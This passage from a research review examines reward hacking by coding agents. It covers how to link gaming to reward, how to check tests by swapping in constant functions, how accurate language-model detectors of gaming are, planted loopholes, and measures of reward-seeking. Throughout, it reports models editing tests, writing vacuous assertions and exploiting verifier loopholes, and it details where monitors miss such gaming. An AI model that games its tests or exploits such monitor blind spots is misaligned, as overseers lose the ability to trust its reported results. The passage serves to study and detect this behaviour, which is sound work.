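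A transcript does not show whether an attempt at gaming affected the reward. In *BenchShield* (2026), annotators found gaming in 314 of 456 transcripts. For almost all of these attempts, the records that the environments normally keep could not establish a link to the reward. To find out, designers have to store each reward with the exact files and test results that produced it.

Designers can check finished tests more directly by running them again. They can replace the function under test with one that always returns the same value. If a test of `is_leap` passes both when the function always returns true and when it always returns false, it does not check the answer. The `is not None` assertion passes in both cases, while a test for the right answer in any particular year fails in one of them. Designers can then run the test on several correct programs to check its soundness and on new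 faulty ones to check its discrimination.

Coding agents now commit tests to public repositories, where anyone can apply such checks. A survey of these tests could show how many are weak, but not whether a reward caused the weakness. The repository contains the test but not the reward that trained the model, or the other tests that the model tried during training. A developer may also have asked for only a quick check, edited the test, or deleted better ones before committing. Models can also write weak tests without reinforcement learning. Steenhoek and colleagues' model often left out assertions before its reinforcement learning began, presumably because it had learned from people's code. To connect a weak test with a reward, researchers would need the reward records and versions of the same model from before and after training, run on the same tasks.

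### How accurate the detectors are

Reading every transcript is impractical, so designers often use a language model to do it. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well this works on 517 transcripts, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts as realistic examples, with instructions to avoid obvious gaming, and three software engineers checked them. The models judged the transcripts one at a time or in groups of up to ten, in which they could compare gamed and honest runs.

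The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. These scores average a model's performance on gamed and honest runs, counting both misses and false alarms, so they are not the share of gamed runs found. Random guessing would score about 50%. A detector that scored 45% with no false alarms would have found only about one gamed run in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 also raised no false alarms on single transcripts, but it missed most gamed runs.

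The three best models all flagged the same 3.5% of honest runs. Each may have raised other false alarms, but they agreed on about 91% of transcripts, so a vote among them would probably change little. They were better at recognising mechanical exploits, such as edited tests, than exploits that can be recognised only by understanding what the user wanted. Identifying the type of gaming became harder as the share of gamed runs in a group rose from 10% to 75%. Comparing runs may therefore help least when an agent in training games most of the time.

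Detectors did much better in two other studies. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate their transcripts, and Jiang and colleagues combined their monitor with simple features of the finished files. How useful a detector is in practice also depends on how common gaming is. The last two columns of the table give the share of flagged runs that would really be gamed, if 1% or 30% of all runs were:

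| Detector | Gamed runs found, per cent | False alarms, per cent of honest runs | Correct flags if 1% are gamed, per cent | Correct flags if 30% are gamed, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full transcript | 82 | 5 | 14 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4, actions only | 44 | 5 | 8 | 79 |
| Monitor by Jiang and colleagues | 99 | 1 | 50 | 98 |

If gaming is rare, most of GPT-5.4's flags would be false alarms even with the full transcript. Designers can use such a detector to choose runs for a person to read, but its individual flags are too unreliable to serve as penalties. The third detector was tested on a different dataset, after training on labelled examples of the same kinds of gaming. When the researchers trained parts of it only on a set in which nearly all gaming consisted of edited tests, most of those parts became much worse at recognising programs written to fit the visible tests. One part's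 AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.671. A monitor trained on agents that write code would presumably also need new examples to recognise vacuous tests or loops in a simulator.

Detection also depends on how the training examples are labelled. Jiang and colleagues compared detectors trained to recognise any attempt at gaming with others trained only on successful attempts. When agents could edit the tests, the first group recognised attempts with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.998, and the second with an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65. Many detectors in the second group had thus learned to score failed attempts lower than honest work.

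Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by planting known loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two loopholes, a hidden solution and readable tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks and records whether the agent uses them. Every use it flags is real, but the measured rate of gaming is a lower bound because agents may find other loopholes. For the toy tester, the designer could let some copies of the simulated ticket machine accept coins while restarting, which the real machine never does, and count how often the tester exploits this flaw. The designer should use these copies only for evaluation, because rewarding the tester for exploiting the flaw would teach it to do so.

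### Whether an agent is inclined to game

Agents do not always learn to use the loopholes available to them. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. Even so, reinforcement learning produced little gaming in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters unless they were prompted to do it. The gap between the weak and secure verifiers grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward.

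The group then trained models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. If one model doesn't game a reward in a trial run, that is therefore weak evidence that the reward is safe for another model, even if both are equally able to find the exploits.

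The instructions and permissions in a trial also affect the result. When the model could not change the tests, Jiang and colleagues cut gaming from 22% to 0.9% of runs by removing the sentences that allowed shortcuts. When it could change them, removing the words "by any means necessary" did not reduce gaming, which went from 16.3% to 19.5% of runs. To estimate the risk in training, a designer should run trials with the training prompt and permissions.

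The experiment by Højmark and colleagues on versions of OpenAI's o3 measures a more general inclination, reward-seeking, without relying on exploits. A designer could adapt it to a model that writes tests by teaching one copy that the grader gives higher scores to long suites but users want short ones, and teaching another copy the reverse. If each copy wrote suites of the length its grader rewarded, the designer would have evidence of reward-seeking before either had found a loophole. The results for o3 and Olmo 3 differed, and neither model was trained specifically to write tests, so it is uncertain whether such a measure would predict gaming in a test-generation agent.
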